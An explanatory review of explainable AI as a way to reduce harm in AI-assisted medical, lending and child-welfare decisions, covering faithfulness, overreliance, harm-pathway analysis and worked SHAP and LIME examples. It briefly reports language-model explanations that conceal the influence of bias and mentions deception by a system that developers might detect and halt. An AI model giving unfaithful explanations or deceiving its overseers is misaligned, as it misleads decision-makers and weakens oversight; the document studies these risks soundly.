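# Explanations as a means of reducing harm in AI-assisted decisions

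## What AI explanations are and which harms they are meant to prevent

An AI explanation is information, given with an AI system's output, about why the system produced that output or what would have changed it. Doctors, loan officers, judges and child-welfare screeners increasingly use such outputs to make decisions, and many of the models involved are too complex for anyone to follow from input to result. The field that develops explanations for these models is called explainable AI, or XAI. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) trace the need for explanations back to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s that already had an explanation component. They also list the purposes people want explanations for. Some are commercial, such as winning acceptance for a system or keeping customers satisfied. Others concern safety, such as exposing faulty reasoning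 so that someone can correct it. An explanation that wins acceptance can still do badly on safety, because a reader who trusts a system more may check it less.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians had to judge why a patient was in respiratory failure. An AI model rated pneumonia as likely, and a heatmap laid colour over the areas of the chest X-ray that had counted most towards the rating, including bone outside the lungs. The researchers had trained the model to predict age, so it responded to features such as bone density, but they presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

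The model's rating was a model error, and the person's diagnosis was a wrong decision. Neither is in itself a harm, which is a setback to someone's health, money, rights, opportunities or understanding. A patient with heart failure would be harmed, for example, if they received antibiotics while the heart failure went untreated. The experiment used case descriptions, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

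An AI model's error does not always cause harm. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, an AI system marked a fracture on a normal X-ray of a child's shoulder, but all 26 radiologists who read the same image correctly called it normal. The AI was a fellow candidate rather than an adviser, so the radiologists did not have to overrule it. Harm can also occur when the model is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to a preventable death. In *Co-Explainers*, Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) treat many AI harms as failures in how people and systems work together: people rely on the output too much or too little, cannot challenge it, or cannot find out who is responsible for it.

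Some wrong decisions also do more harm than others, so an error count doesn't measure harm. Child-welfare agencies in the United States received nearly four million referrals in 2021, and for each one a screener had to choose between investigating and closing the file. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) notes that a needless investigation can leave a family with lasting distress, lost income and stigma, while a wrongly closed file can leave a child in an abusive home and, at worst, end in the child's death. An explanation that halved the number of needless investigations but slightly increased the number of wrongly closed files might lower the error rate and still increase the overall harm.

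People attribute many harms to AI besides those from AI-assisted decisions. One classification that Herrera and colleagues review covers more than 1,500 real incidents in nine categories, including physical, financial, political and environmental harm. Explaining an output can help reduce only the harms that someone can prevent before the output takes effect or reverse afterwards. Herrera and colleagues want explanation to become an infrastructure for mitigating harm, but they concede that it will not address causes such as institutional incentives or the displacement of labour.

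### The main forms of explanation

A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. The heatmap on the X-ray is one, with regions of the image as the inputs. For a loan application, it would be a list of numbers, one for each input, such as income, debts and years in the current job. For a text of *n* words, it is a list of *n* scores, (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *a*ᵢ estimates how much the *i*-th word mattered to the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates a weakness of the format with a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The scores can pick out the name "Rodney" as important, but they cannot show that it mattered because it appeared in both the claim and the evidence. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, the most common attribution tools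 in health care are SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, which estimate the shares in different ways.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank telling a refused applicant that they would have been approved with an income above $3,000. They contrast this with a list of the hundred most important features, which would not help the applicant work out what to do next.

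Other explanations show past cases that resemble the present one. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, chose example images to explain an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Medical experts who saw them could predict what the AI would diagnose, and they certified its diagnosis more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), however, six radiology experts who saw typical cases alongside scores for visual characteristics trusted the model more after a wrong prediction when the prediction came with an explanation than when it came with none. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to treat trust as a measure of safety.

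Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* gives the examples of simple rules, linear regression and decision trees, in which a reader can work out how much weight each parameter carries. Claims that something is "inherently interpretable" still need checking. Researchers once said this of attention, a component of language models that weights the words of the input, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights show what drives the output.

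Finally, language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which physicians received a model's advice on radiology cases in one of three formats: a standard answer, a differential diagnosis (a set of possible conditions to compare), or a chain of thought (intermediate steps followed by an answer).

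Most of these examples are local explanations, which concern one output, such as one X-ray or one refusal. A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall. The type of explanation affects which faults a reader might find. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise the signature of an emergency-room device, because pneumonia was much more common among patients scanned there. An explanation of a single image might make this look like a quirk, whereas a summary over thousands of images could show that the model depended on the signature.

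An explanation of this kind, whatever its form, describes the system, not the world. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy", and that even data scientists with experience in causal inference confuse the two. A model may predict default accurately from a stand-in for the real cause, and a true explanation of that model would then poorly explain why the applicant is not credit-worthy. The same refusal may also have several true explanations, each citing different inputs.

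### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating the two, since either can occur without the other. If a bank's explanation cites "employment stability" and the bank's model never uses that information, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The heatmap in the pneumonia case was faithful but implausible, because it highlighted bone, which the model did respond to but which is no basis for diagnosing pneumonia. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the attached reasons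 for the model's own. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found such explanations from language models. Some concealed the influence of social bias on a model's answers, and others misstated which medical evidence had affected the answers. Because any explanation simplifies the model, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful it is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

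They also use an invented system to show that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful to the model. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation looks odd and makes them suspicious, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Tests of whether an explanation prevents harm therefore have to be separate from tests of whether it is faithful.

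Neither property guarantees that an explanation is medically correct. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had three radiologists rate how much accurate clinical information each explanation of a chest X-ray contained, and then showed the explanations to 85 doctors and medical students. In one case the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, and the poor explanation helped participants notice the mistake. In another it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, and the largely accurate information in the explanation drew participants into agreeing.

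Agreement of that sort is overreliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice. The clinicians who diagnosed pneumonia on the AI's advice are an example. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the doctor dismissed an accurate diagnosis. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance more strictly, requiring that the person was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The choice of definition changes how many cases count as overreliance. A clinician who suspected pneumonia before seeing the AI's rating overrelied by the first definition but not by the second. When the clinician and the AI agree from the start, the outcome doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. Accepting all advice is no solution even if the system is very accurate, because the results are good on average but nobody catches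 the system's errors.

Designers hope for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. If a doctor alone reads 80 per cent of scans correctly and the AI alone reads 85 per cent, the two together must exceed 85 per cent to achieve it. A joint score of 83 per cent would fall short, although the doctor would have improved. Rogha gives the usual reason for expecting complementary performance, that models are fast and consistent while people understand context.

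The effect of an explanation should be measured against AI-only support, in which people see the AI's advice without an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heatmap added. The heatmap therefore raised accuracy by 0.8 of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Comparing the heatmap result only with unaided accuracy would wrongly attribute the whole gain of six percentage points to the explanation.

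### Who uses explanations

Developers and auditors can examine many outputs at once and can change or withdraw a model before it affects anyone. They hope explanations will reveal faults like the emergency-room device. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health, favours using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

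Decision-makers, the people who receive the advice and decide, have one case to judge and little time. They could use an explanation to reject wrong advice and keep correct advice, but reading it takes time. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray when the advice had no explanation and 43 seconds when it came with both a heatmap and a text explanation.

When someone else makes the decision, the person it affects usually sees the explanation only afterwards. A borrower who is refused a loan and learns that $200 more income would have been enough may be able to earn it. This is recourse, the ability to get a better outcome by changing something within one's power. If the bank recorded the income wrongly, the same explanation gives the borrower grounds to demand review and correction, which is called contestability.

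Regulators could use explanations to check whether a practice is legal, for instance whether a lender's model uses gender where the law forbids it. But the regulators would depend on what the lender chooses to show. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a woman a loan and cites her income, her job tenure and the size of the loan. The bank withholds an equally true counterfactual explanation, that the model would have approved her if she had been a man.

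No single explanation is likely to suit all of these readers. Detail that helps a developer can overwhelm a borrower, and an explanation simple enough for the borrower may not satisfy a regulator.

### The assumption behind explanations as a safeguard

All these uses assume that understanding a system's reasons lets people prevent the harm it would otherwise cause. Law and official guidance have adopted this assumption. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), whose trial supplied the pneumonia case, notes that regulatory guidance called for explanations as a remedy for model errors before anyone had established that they work. Critics, including Martens and colleagues, argue that explanations may create only an illusion of accountability, while the true reasons for a decision escape scrutiny.

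Martens and colleagues base this charge on the lack of an agreed standard for a good explanation, which leaves providers free to issue bad ones. An explanation may be unfaithful, or irrelevant to the person who receives it. It may also be unstable. SHAP, for example, can return different sets of important features for the same case when run with different random seeds. An explanation may also disclose too much. If a card company explains that it flagged a payment for being a round amount, fraudsters learn to avoid round amounts. Martens and colleagues expect harms including wrong decisions, loss of privacy, manipulation, concealed discrimination and the rejection of systems that would have helped.

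Most of their examples are hypothetical, so they show that these harms are possible but not how often they occur. They call explanations vital and object only to using them indiscriminately. Babic and colleagues had gone further in 2021, arguing, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, that rationales built after the fact for an opaque model yield "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how it works. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends the field against criticisms of its reliability.

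A hypothetical case from Martens and colleagues raises a problem for the assumption even though the model makes no error. An AI system predicts that a defendant has a low risk of reoffending. The explanation lists the features that mattered most: unstable employment, little community support and a criminal record. The judge reads the list as evidence against the defendant and rejects a plea agreement, although the model had weighed the same features and still predicted a low risk.

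## Tracing the steps from an explanation to a prevented harm

The judge who took a list of risk factors as evidence against a low-risk defendant had a true explanation and still made a worse decision. To foresee such failures, a designer can write down the pathway, which is everything that has to happen between the explanation and the outcome. The designer has to start from a particular harm, because an explanation that helps with one problem may do nothing for another.

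In *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2025) give a philosophical reason for tracing these steps. They argue that explainability is valuable only as a means to certain ends, and question the common claim that good AI is explainable AI. Anyone who calls for an explanation should therefore name the end and show how the explanation would achieve it. They find "users' needs" too vague an end. As Herrera and colleagues summarise the worry, designers and institutions often decide what users need, and the people affected by a decision have no say.

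In *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024) distinguish functional purposes, such as debugging a system; social or economic purposes, such as satisfying a user who finds a robot's behaviour odd; and normative purposes, such as giving reasons for a loan refusal so that the applicant can contest it. An explanation could satisfy the robot's user without preventing any harm. Institutions may also owe people reasons for decisions about them, whatever the consequences. If so, a bank should explain a refusal even when nothing could change it, but it could not then present the explanation as a safeguard.

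### Listing the steps

The procedure begins by naming the harm and the person who would suffer it. The next question is who could still stop the harm, and until when. In the case of the misleading pneumonia rating, the harm would be heart failure left untreated, and the clinician could prevent it until the delay did lasting damage. For the heatmap to help, the following would have to happen in order:

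1. The explanation is faithful: the heatmap marks the areas that the model responded to.
2. The clinician sees it before deciding.
3. The clinician reads it instead of going straight to the model's rating.
4. The clinician understands it, and knows that colour marks influence on the rating and not disease.
5. The explanation reveals the fault, because the coloured areas include bone outside the lungs.
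6. The clinician has the knowledge to recognise the fault and the authority to overrule the model.
7. The action corrects the outcome: the clinician diagnoses heart failure and treats it in time.

If *p*ₖ is the probability that step *k* succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded, the probability that the whole pathway works is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇. With a probability of 0.9 at every step, the product is 0.48, so the pathway would fail more than half the time. If any step has a probability of zero, improving the other steps cannot make the pathway work. For example, a more faithful heatmap does not help a clinician who never opens it. Even when every step succeeds, the explanation prevents no additional harm if the clinician would have rejected the advice anyway.

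*MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) identifies two main risks of explanations: they may be unfaithful to the model, and users may not understand them. It first recommends using a model that people can interpret directly, where the task allows. It also recommends validating explanations for their mathematical properties and their effect on users' understanding. These checks cover the start of the pathway from explanation to prevented harm, but an explanation could pass both and still reach a clinician too late.

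*Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* (BMJ, 2024) draws on interviews with software engineers in computational cardiology and examines what clinicians can expect from explanations in urgent care. Experts often call for as much explanation as is technically feasible. But a clinician who has half a minute cannot use an explanation that takes a minute to read, and trying to read it could delay treatment.

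A faithful explanation that the clinician reads and understands may also fail to reveal the fault. Suppose a model misclassifies fluid in a patch of lung as infection, and a heatmap colours that patch. The heatmap correctly shows where the model responded, but not how the model classified the patch. The clinician would see colour in a plausible place and have no new reason to doubt the model's output.

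Even when a fault is visible, the reader has to be able to recognise it. Scott Robbins, whose objections Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi discuss, argues that demanding explanations from high-risk systems is contradictory. People build such systems for problems in which they do not know which factors matter, so they have no standard for judging the system's reasons. The objection has force for a model that finds new patterns in scans. But a reader can often recognise a bad reason without knowing all the good ones. For example, a clinician who could not list every sign of pneumonia still knows that bone density isn't one. Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi agree with Robbins that not every system needs explaining, but they deny that anyone can decide in advance which algorithms or decisions need explanations, because that depends on who explains what to whom, and in what setting.

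The person overseeing a system also needs the authority to act on an explanation. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, a researcher's summary of a paper on AI and justice, argues that transparency is meaningless without it. According to the summary, human oversight requires "the effective power to disagree" and a right to contest the output. A junior doctor and a consultant may read the same heatmap, but the junior doctor has less power to disagree if departing from the AI's advice requires the consultant's signature.

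European law covers parts of the pathway from explanation to prevented harm. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) cite the EU AI Act's requirements that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the outputs appropriately and that human oversight prevent undue reliance. Interpretation alone does not secure that oversight, because a clinician who interprets a heatmap correctly may still lack the knowledge to find the fault or the authority to overrule the model.

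One known exception to the first step is a warning signal like the odd punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which could prevent harm without being faithful. Anyone who relies on such a signal has to show that it appears mainly when the model is wrong, because readers can't use its content to check whether the model is right.

### Four pathways

Explanations can prevent harm by helping someone repair a model, reject wrong advice, correct discrimination, or contest a decision and obtain recourse. These uses differ in who reads the explanation, what fault the reader needs to find, and how soon they must act.

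To repair a model, a developer needs to find a fault that recurs over many outputs, such as the pneumonia model's dependence on the signature of an emergency-room device. The developer must then remove the fault without introducing another, and the hospital must install the new version. One successful repair can protect every later patient, but it does nothing for patients the old model has already harmed.

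Rejecting wrong advice protects one person at a time. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) states the usual hope that explanations reduce the risk of an inappropriate decision because people can reason about matters outside the model's competence. Its example is someone near the boundary between two classifications, whom a human might classify differently for reasons the model doesn't account for. For instance, a loan officer might know that an applicant has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. This pathway therefore works only if the decision-maker has information the model lacks and can see from the explanation that the model left it out.

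Discrimination may be invisible in any one case. A refused applicant sees only their own refusal, and a loan officer may see a hundred without noticing that the model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. An auditor who compares explanations across thousands of applicants is more likely to notice. The auditor then needs the power to make the lender change the model, and applicants who were already refused benefit only if the lender reopens their cases.

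Contest and recourse begin after the decision. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of Anne, whose loan application listed her salary with two digits transposed. The account starts from the rule that one ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers one's end. Anne's end is to hold only true beliefs, and an explanation that leads her to discover the error achieves it. If her end is to get the loan, she must also complain in time, and the lender must accept the complaint, correct the salary and assess her again. An applicant whose salary was recorded correctly has nothing to contest on that ground and needs recourse instead. In both cases the applicant has already gone without the loan for some time, so contest and recourse can shorten the harm but not prevent all of it.

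### Weighing prevented harm against added harm

A reviewer should also trace how an explanation could cause harm. *The data ethics challenges of explainable AI and their knowledge-based solutions* (2020) warned that explanations might create a false sense of control and so become an ethical risk themselves. In *Nullius in explanans*, Nannini, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) developed a method for assessing such risks. Their literature review identified technical risks, such as a lack of robustness, and contextual ones, such as how readers receive an explanation and who is accountable for it. According to Herrera and colleagues, the list includes "fairwashing", in which an explanation makes an unfair model look fair. Nannini and colleagues want organisations to assess and document these risks in layers, as they would the risks of the AI system. They illustrate the method with a conceptual case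 study and acknowledge that the framework is theoretical, so a hospital could use it to identify possible risks but not to estimate how often they occur.

A risk alone does not justify withholding an explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data-protection law, found that the main technical risk the experts identified was reverse engineering, in which outsiders use explanations to work out how a system functions. It concluded that providers should use explanations with care rather than abandon them. Whether an explanation is worth its risks depends on how much harm it could prevent and how much it could cause.

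For the pathway of rejecting wrong advice, a short formula makes the comparison. An explanation that makes people more critical may lead them to reject more wrong advice and also more right advice. Let *N* be the number of cases and *e* the AI's error rate, so that the AI gives wrong advice in *eN* cases and right advice in (1 − *e*)*N*. Let *h*₁ be the average harm when someone accepts wrong advice, and *h*₂ the average harm when someone rejects right advice. Finally, let Δ*a* be the change in the share of wrong advice that people accept, and Δ*r* the change in the share of right advice that they reject, both compared with AI-only support. Then:

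change in harm = *N*[*e* · *h*₁ · Δ*a* + (1 − *e*) · *h*₂ · Δ*r*]

A negative result means the explanation reduced harm. Suppose an AI with a 10 per cent error rate advises on 1,000 cases. An explanation lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 70 to 60 per cent and raises rejection of right advice from 5 to 7 per cent.

| | AI-only support | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 100 cases) | 70 | 60 | −10 |
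| Right advice rejected (of 900 cases) | 45 | 63 | +18 |
| All bad decisions | 115 | 123 | +8 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 87.7% | −0.8 points |

Rejection of right advice rose by only two percentage points, but right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so the rise adds more mistakes than the fall in acceptance of wrong advice removes. The change in harm is 18*h*₂ − 10*h*₁. Harm falls only if *h*₁ is more than 1.8 times *h*₂, but accuracy drops either way. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, total harm rises by 7 per cent. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, total harm falls by 11 per cent, yet the explanation would look like a failure in a study that reported only accuracy.

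The threshold depends heavily on the AI's error rate. If behaviour changes in the same way but the AI errs in 5 per cent of cases, the explanation prevents 5 bad decisions and causes 19, so *h*₁ would have to exceed 3.8 times *h*₂. At an error rate of 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.8. An explanation that reduces net harm with one version of a model may therefore increase it with a more accurate version.

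The table assumes that whoever rejects wrong advice decides correctly. That holds when there are only two options, as when a child-welfare screener must either investigate or close the file. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one, and fewer than ten decisions would then improve. A wrongly closed file and a needless investigation also do different amounts of harm, which an average can hide, so a reviewer should apply the formula to each kind of advice separately and add the results. The formula also omits reading time. The seven extra seconds per X-ray in Kayser and colleagues' study would come to nearly two hours over 1,000 X-rays.

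### The Co-Explainers proposal

*Co-Explainers*, a March 2026 paper by Herrera and colleagues, is the most extensive attempt to match explanations to harms. It compiles 50 harms from earlier classifications, policy documents and academic work, groups them into six clusters, and assigns each cluster functions that explanations should perform. The first three columns of the table summarise this scheme. The last column applies the pathway test of whether someone who read the explanation could stop the harm.

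| Cluster | Number of harms | Assigned function of explanations | Could a reader stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic integrity | 10 | Show why the system gave this output and not another, how uncertain it is, and where the information came from | Yes, for a false statement that the reader can check; no, for the gradual loss of skill from leaving thought to machines |
| Fairness and representation | 6 | Show whether protected characteristics influenced an output and what would have changed it | Yes, for a biased lending rule that an auditor can have changed; no, for software that a disabled person cannot use |
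| Agency and autonomy | 7 | Reveal a system's internal goals, its plans and changes in its behaviour | Possibly, for deception that developers detect in time to halt the system; no, for the decline of staff expertise |
| Structural and sociotechnical | 10 | Display social and environmental effects | No, for unemployment, energy use or unequal access to computing power |
| Security and safety | 9 | Explain alarms and show how a model fails on unusual inputs | Yes, for a failure that an operator can interrupt; no, for misuse by the reader |
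| Institutional and governance trust | 8 | Keep audit trails and give each role a suitable justification | Yes, where an appeal body must act on complaints; no, where nobody enforces the rules |

Herrera and colleagues object to explanations that a system delivers once and never revises. They propose a "co-explainer", which works in a repeating loop of four stages: explain, feedback, update, govern. The system first explains its output, for example with a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation. The user may then ask why it did not choose another option, or challenge the result as unfair. In response, the system supplies more evidence, states its uncertainty, records the challenge and, if necessary, passes the case to a human reviewer. The final stage uses audits, performance dashboards and justifications written for particular roles, which are meant to keep the institution accountable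 even when nobody can inspect the model's internal workings.

In their lending scenario, a refused applicant learns that her credit score is below the 650 threshold, and the system suggests changes that could reverse the decision. She can submit new documents, and the system sends borderline cases to a person. The credit officer sees how much each feature contributed and how confident the model was, and auditors see how the decision complies with anti-discrimination law.

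The loop could strengthen two weak points of a pathway. A judge who misread a list of risk factors could ask why the model still predicted a low risk, and an applicant without authority over the decision could reach someone who had it. But the loop adds a step, because the user has to know what to ask. Herrera and colleagues recognise that people with little expertise may not be able to express their concerns, and suggest offering them standard types of question.

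The update stage carries its own risk. Herrera and colleagues do not want a co-explainer to change its conclusions just to please a user, since conversational systems already tend to agree with people who are mistaken. Yet in their radiology scenario, when a doctor overrides the AI and gives a reason, the system adjusts how it weights similar cases in future. If the doctor was wrong, the system could repeat the mistake with later patients. The scenario's dashboard tracks how often doctors override the system, but not which overrides were right.

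Herrera and colleagues describe their work as a position paper with no original empirical measurements or quantitative validation. They rated the likelihood and impact of each cluster in words, judging security and safety harms, for instance, to be low to medium in likelihood and very high in impact. They present the two scenarios as illustrations and leave the comparison of interactive and static explanations to later trials.

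Their method also limits what the mapping can prove. They grouped the harms partly by the kind of interactive explanation each seemed to call for, so every cluster was bound to have a function for explanations. They meant to include only harms that plausibly arise from, or grow with, people's reliance on AI outputs, but some of the 50 fit that criterion poorly. The energy data centres use, for example, does not depend on whether a doctor accepts an AI's diagnosis.

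### Harms that explanations cannot reach

An explanation cannot prevent a harm if nobody who reads it can remove the harm's cause. Job displacement is the clearest case. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with an AI system because the system is cheaper. A faithful explanation of every claim decision would not change the difference in cost. The dismissed staff could read the explanations but could not reverse the decision to replace them, and the managers who could reverse it already know why they made it. Good explanations might speed up the replacement if they persuaded customers to accept the system.

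The displays that Herrera and colleagues propose for structural harms could still be useful, since a legislature might act on figures for job losses or carbon emissions. But such figures describe the effects of using a system, not why it produced an output. They would help prevent harm by informing legislation, and an explanation of an individual insurance claim would contribute little to that.

Institutional incentives can stop an explanation from preventing harm. If a lender profited from a discriminatory rule and no regulator were willing to act, the rule would stay even if the auditor's explanation were faithful, clear and correct. Herrera and colleagues concede this limit and add that an institution could use a co-explainer to shift responsibility onto users without giving them any real recourse. An applicant who received an explanation and did not appeal might then seem to have accepted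 the refusal, although an appeal would have achieved nothing.

Explanations can only partly address some other harms. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, describe "hermeneutic harm", which people suffer when they cannot make sense of an unexpected or damaging event. Explainable AI may reduce the risk in some cases, but they argue that the harm would persist even if every opaque system became transparent. Parents whose child died after an agency closed the file could learn exactly which inputs produced the low risk score, but they might still not understand why the agency left such a decision to a score.

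## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

Almost all the ways an explanation can prevent harm depend on its being faithful to the model, and readers can't tell whether it is just by looking at it. A clinician who sees a patch of lung highlighted on a heatmap can't tell whether the model responded to that patch or the heatmap tool made an error. Someone with access to the model has to check this beforehand. They also need to know how the tool calculates its numbers, because two tools can both work as intended and still give different numbers for the same prediction.

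### How LIME and SHAP work

Suppose a bank's model uses two facts about each applicant. Let *a* be 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and 0 if not, and let *b* be 1 if the applicant has a debt in collection and 0 if not. The model predicts the risk of default, in per cent, as

*f* = 10 + 4*a* + 2*b* + 2*ab*

The last term adds two points only when both facts are true. An applicant scores 10 if neither fact is true and 18 if both are. To explain the score of 18, a feature attribution has to divide the extra 8 points between the two facts, but two of those points are hard to divide because neither fact produces them alone.

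Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 to explain a model's output on a single case. The software makes altered copies of the case, for instance by dropping words from a text or covering patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple model, a weighted sum, to the results, giving most importance to the copies that closely resemble the case, and presents the weights as the explanation.

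The applicant with both problems has three altered copies: one with only the missed payment (score 14), one with only the debt (12) and one with neither (10). If LIME gives no weight to the copy with neither, because it differs most from the real applicant, the best fit assigns 6 points to the missed payment and 4 to the debt. If LIME weights all the cases equally, it assigns 5 and 3. The developer chooses how quickly a copy's weight falls as it differs more from the real applicant, and that choice alone can change the explanation.

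Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a baseline, here an applicant with neither problem. SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the case's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order of switching.

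| Order of switching | Change due to missed payment | Change due to debt in collection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then debt | 14 − 10 = 4 | 18 − 14 = 4 |
| Debt, then missed payment | 18 − 12 = 6 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 3 |

The missed payment receives 5 and the debt receives 3, which together account for the full difference of 8. For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

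φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *f*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have the case's values and the rest keep their baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually tests a sample of them. This is one reason different random seeds can produce different explanations of the same case.

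*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index to explain a model that recommends insulin doses. The index reports joint effects separately, so for the loan applicant it would give 4 to the missed payment, 2 to the debt and 2 to the combination.

These figures describe the model, so they do not show that missed payments cause defaults. They also do not show how much the score would change if one input changed. The debt's share is 3, but clearing the debt would lower the score by 4, from 18 to 14, which a search for counterfactual explanations would find directly. The shares do not show that the prediction is right, either. If only 5 per cent of such applicants defaulted, the shares of 5 and 3 would still describe the model accurately, even though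 the model overstated the risk more than threefold.

### Baselines and correlated inputs

The shares depend on the baseline. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who also missed a payment but has no debt in collection. The baseline score is then 14, so the missed payment gets 0 points and the debt gets all 4. The arithmetic is correct, but an applicant who saw a zero beside "missed payment" might conclude that it hadn't affected the score. SHAP software commonly averages over a sample of past records instead of using one person as the baseline. If the bank replaced a sample of all applicants with a sample of refused ones, the explanations could change even though the model stayed the same.

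Shapley values can also mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose that in the bank's records, missed payments and debts in collection always occur together. The scores of 14 and 12 then belong to applicants unlike any the model was trained on. Those scores may be arbitrary, yet the Shapley values depend on them. A lender could exploit this to conceal discrimination by building a model that treats applicants fairly only when their details are unrealistic.

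Some versions of SHAP avoid unrealistic applicants by filling in each missing input with its likely value. Adding the missed payment then also fills in the debt, so the score rises to 18 in one step. Whichever input is added first receives all 8 points, so each input averages 4. But these versions would also give the debt 4 points if the model were *f* = 10 + 8*a*, which does not use the debt. A developer therefore has to choose between testing the model on unrealistic cases and crediting inputs that the model may ignore.

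| Method used to explain the score of 18 | Missed payment | Debt in collection | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with an applicant with neither problem | 5 | 3 | – |
| SHAP, compared with an applicant who only missed a payment | 0 | 4 | – |
| SHAP, with missing inputs inferred from the others | 4 | 4 | – |
| LIME, ignoring the most distant copy | 6 | 4 | – |
| Shapley Taylor Interaction Index | 4 | 2 | 2 |

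A bank that shows any of these rows to a loan officer should record the method, baseline and settings, because nobody will be able to interpret the numbers later without them.

### Testing an explanation method

Anyone can work out the shares by hand for a formula this short, but not for a model with millions of weights, so developers have to test that model's explanations indirectly.

A quick way to rule out a bad explanation method is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys what the model learned, and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Heatmaps from some methods, including Grad-CAM, changed as they should. Those from guided backpropagation barely changed because they mainly traced edges in the image, so they would have looked convincing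 whatever the model had learned. A method that fails this test cannot be describing what the model learned, but one that passes may still describe it wrongly.

The next check is to delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes more than it does after deleting inputs at random. If the output doesn't change, that casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't disprove it, because the model may use several inputs that can each produce the same output. For example, a fire alarm with two smoke sensors will still sound if one is disconnected and the other detects smoke. Deletion can also make an input seem important when it isn't. If a developer blacks out part of an X-ray, the output may change because the model wasn't trained on images with black squares, rather than because that part of the lung mattered. In a related check, He and colleagues shuffled the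 values of inputs to their insulin model and found that earlier insulin doses had a strong influence, broadly in line with their explanations. This supports their account of the model as a whole, but not the explanation for any particular patient.

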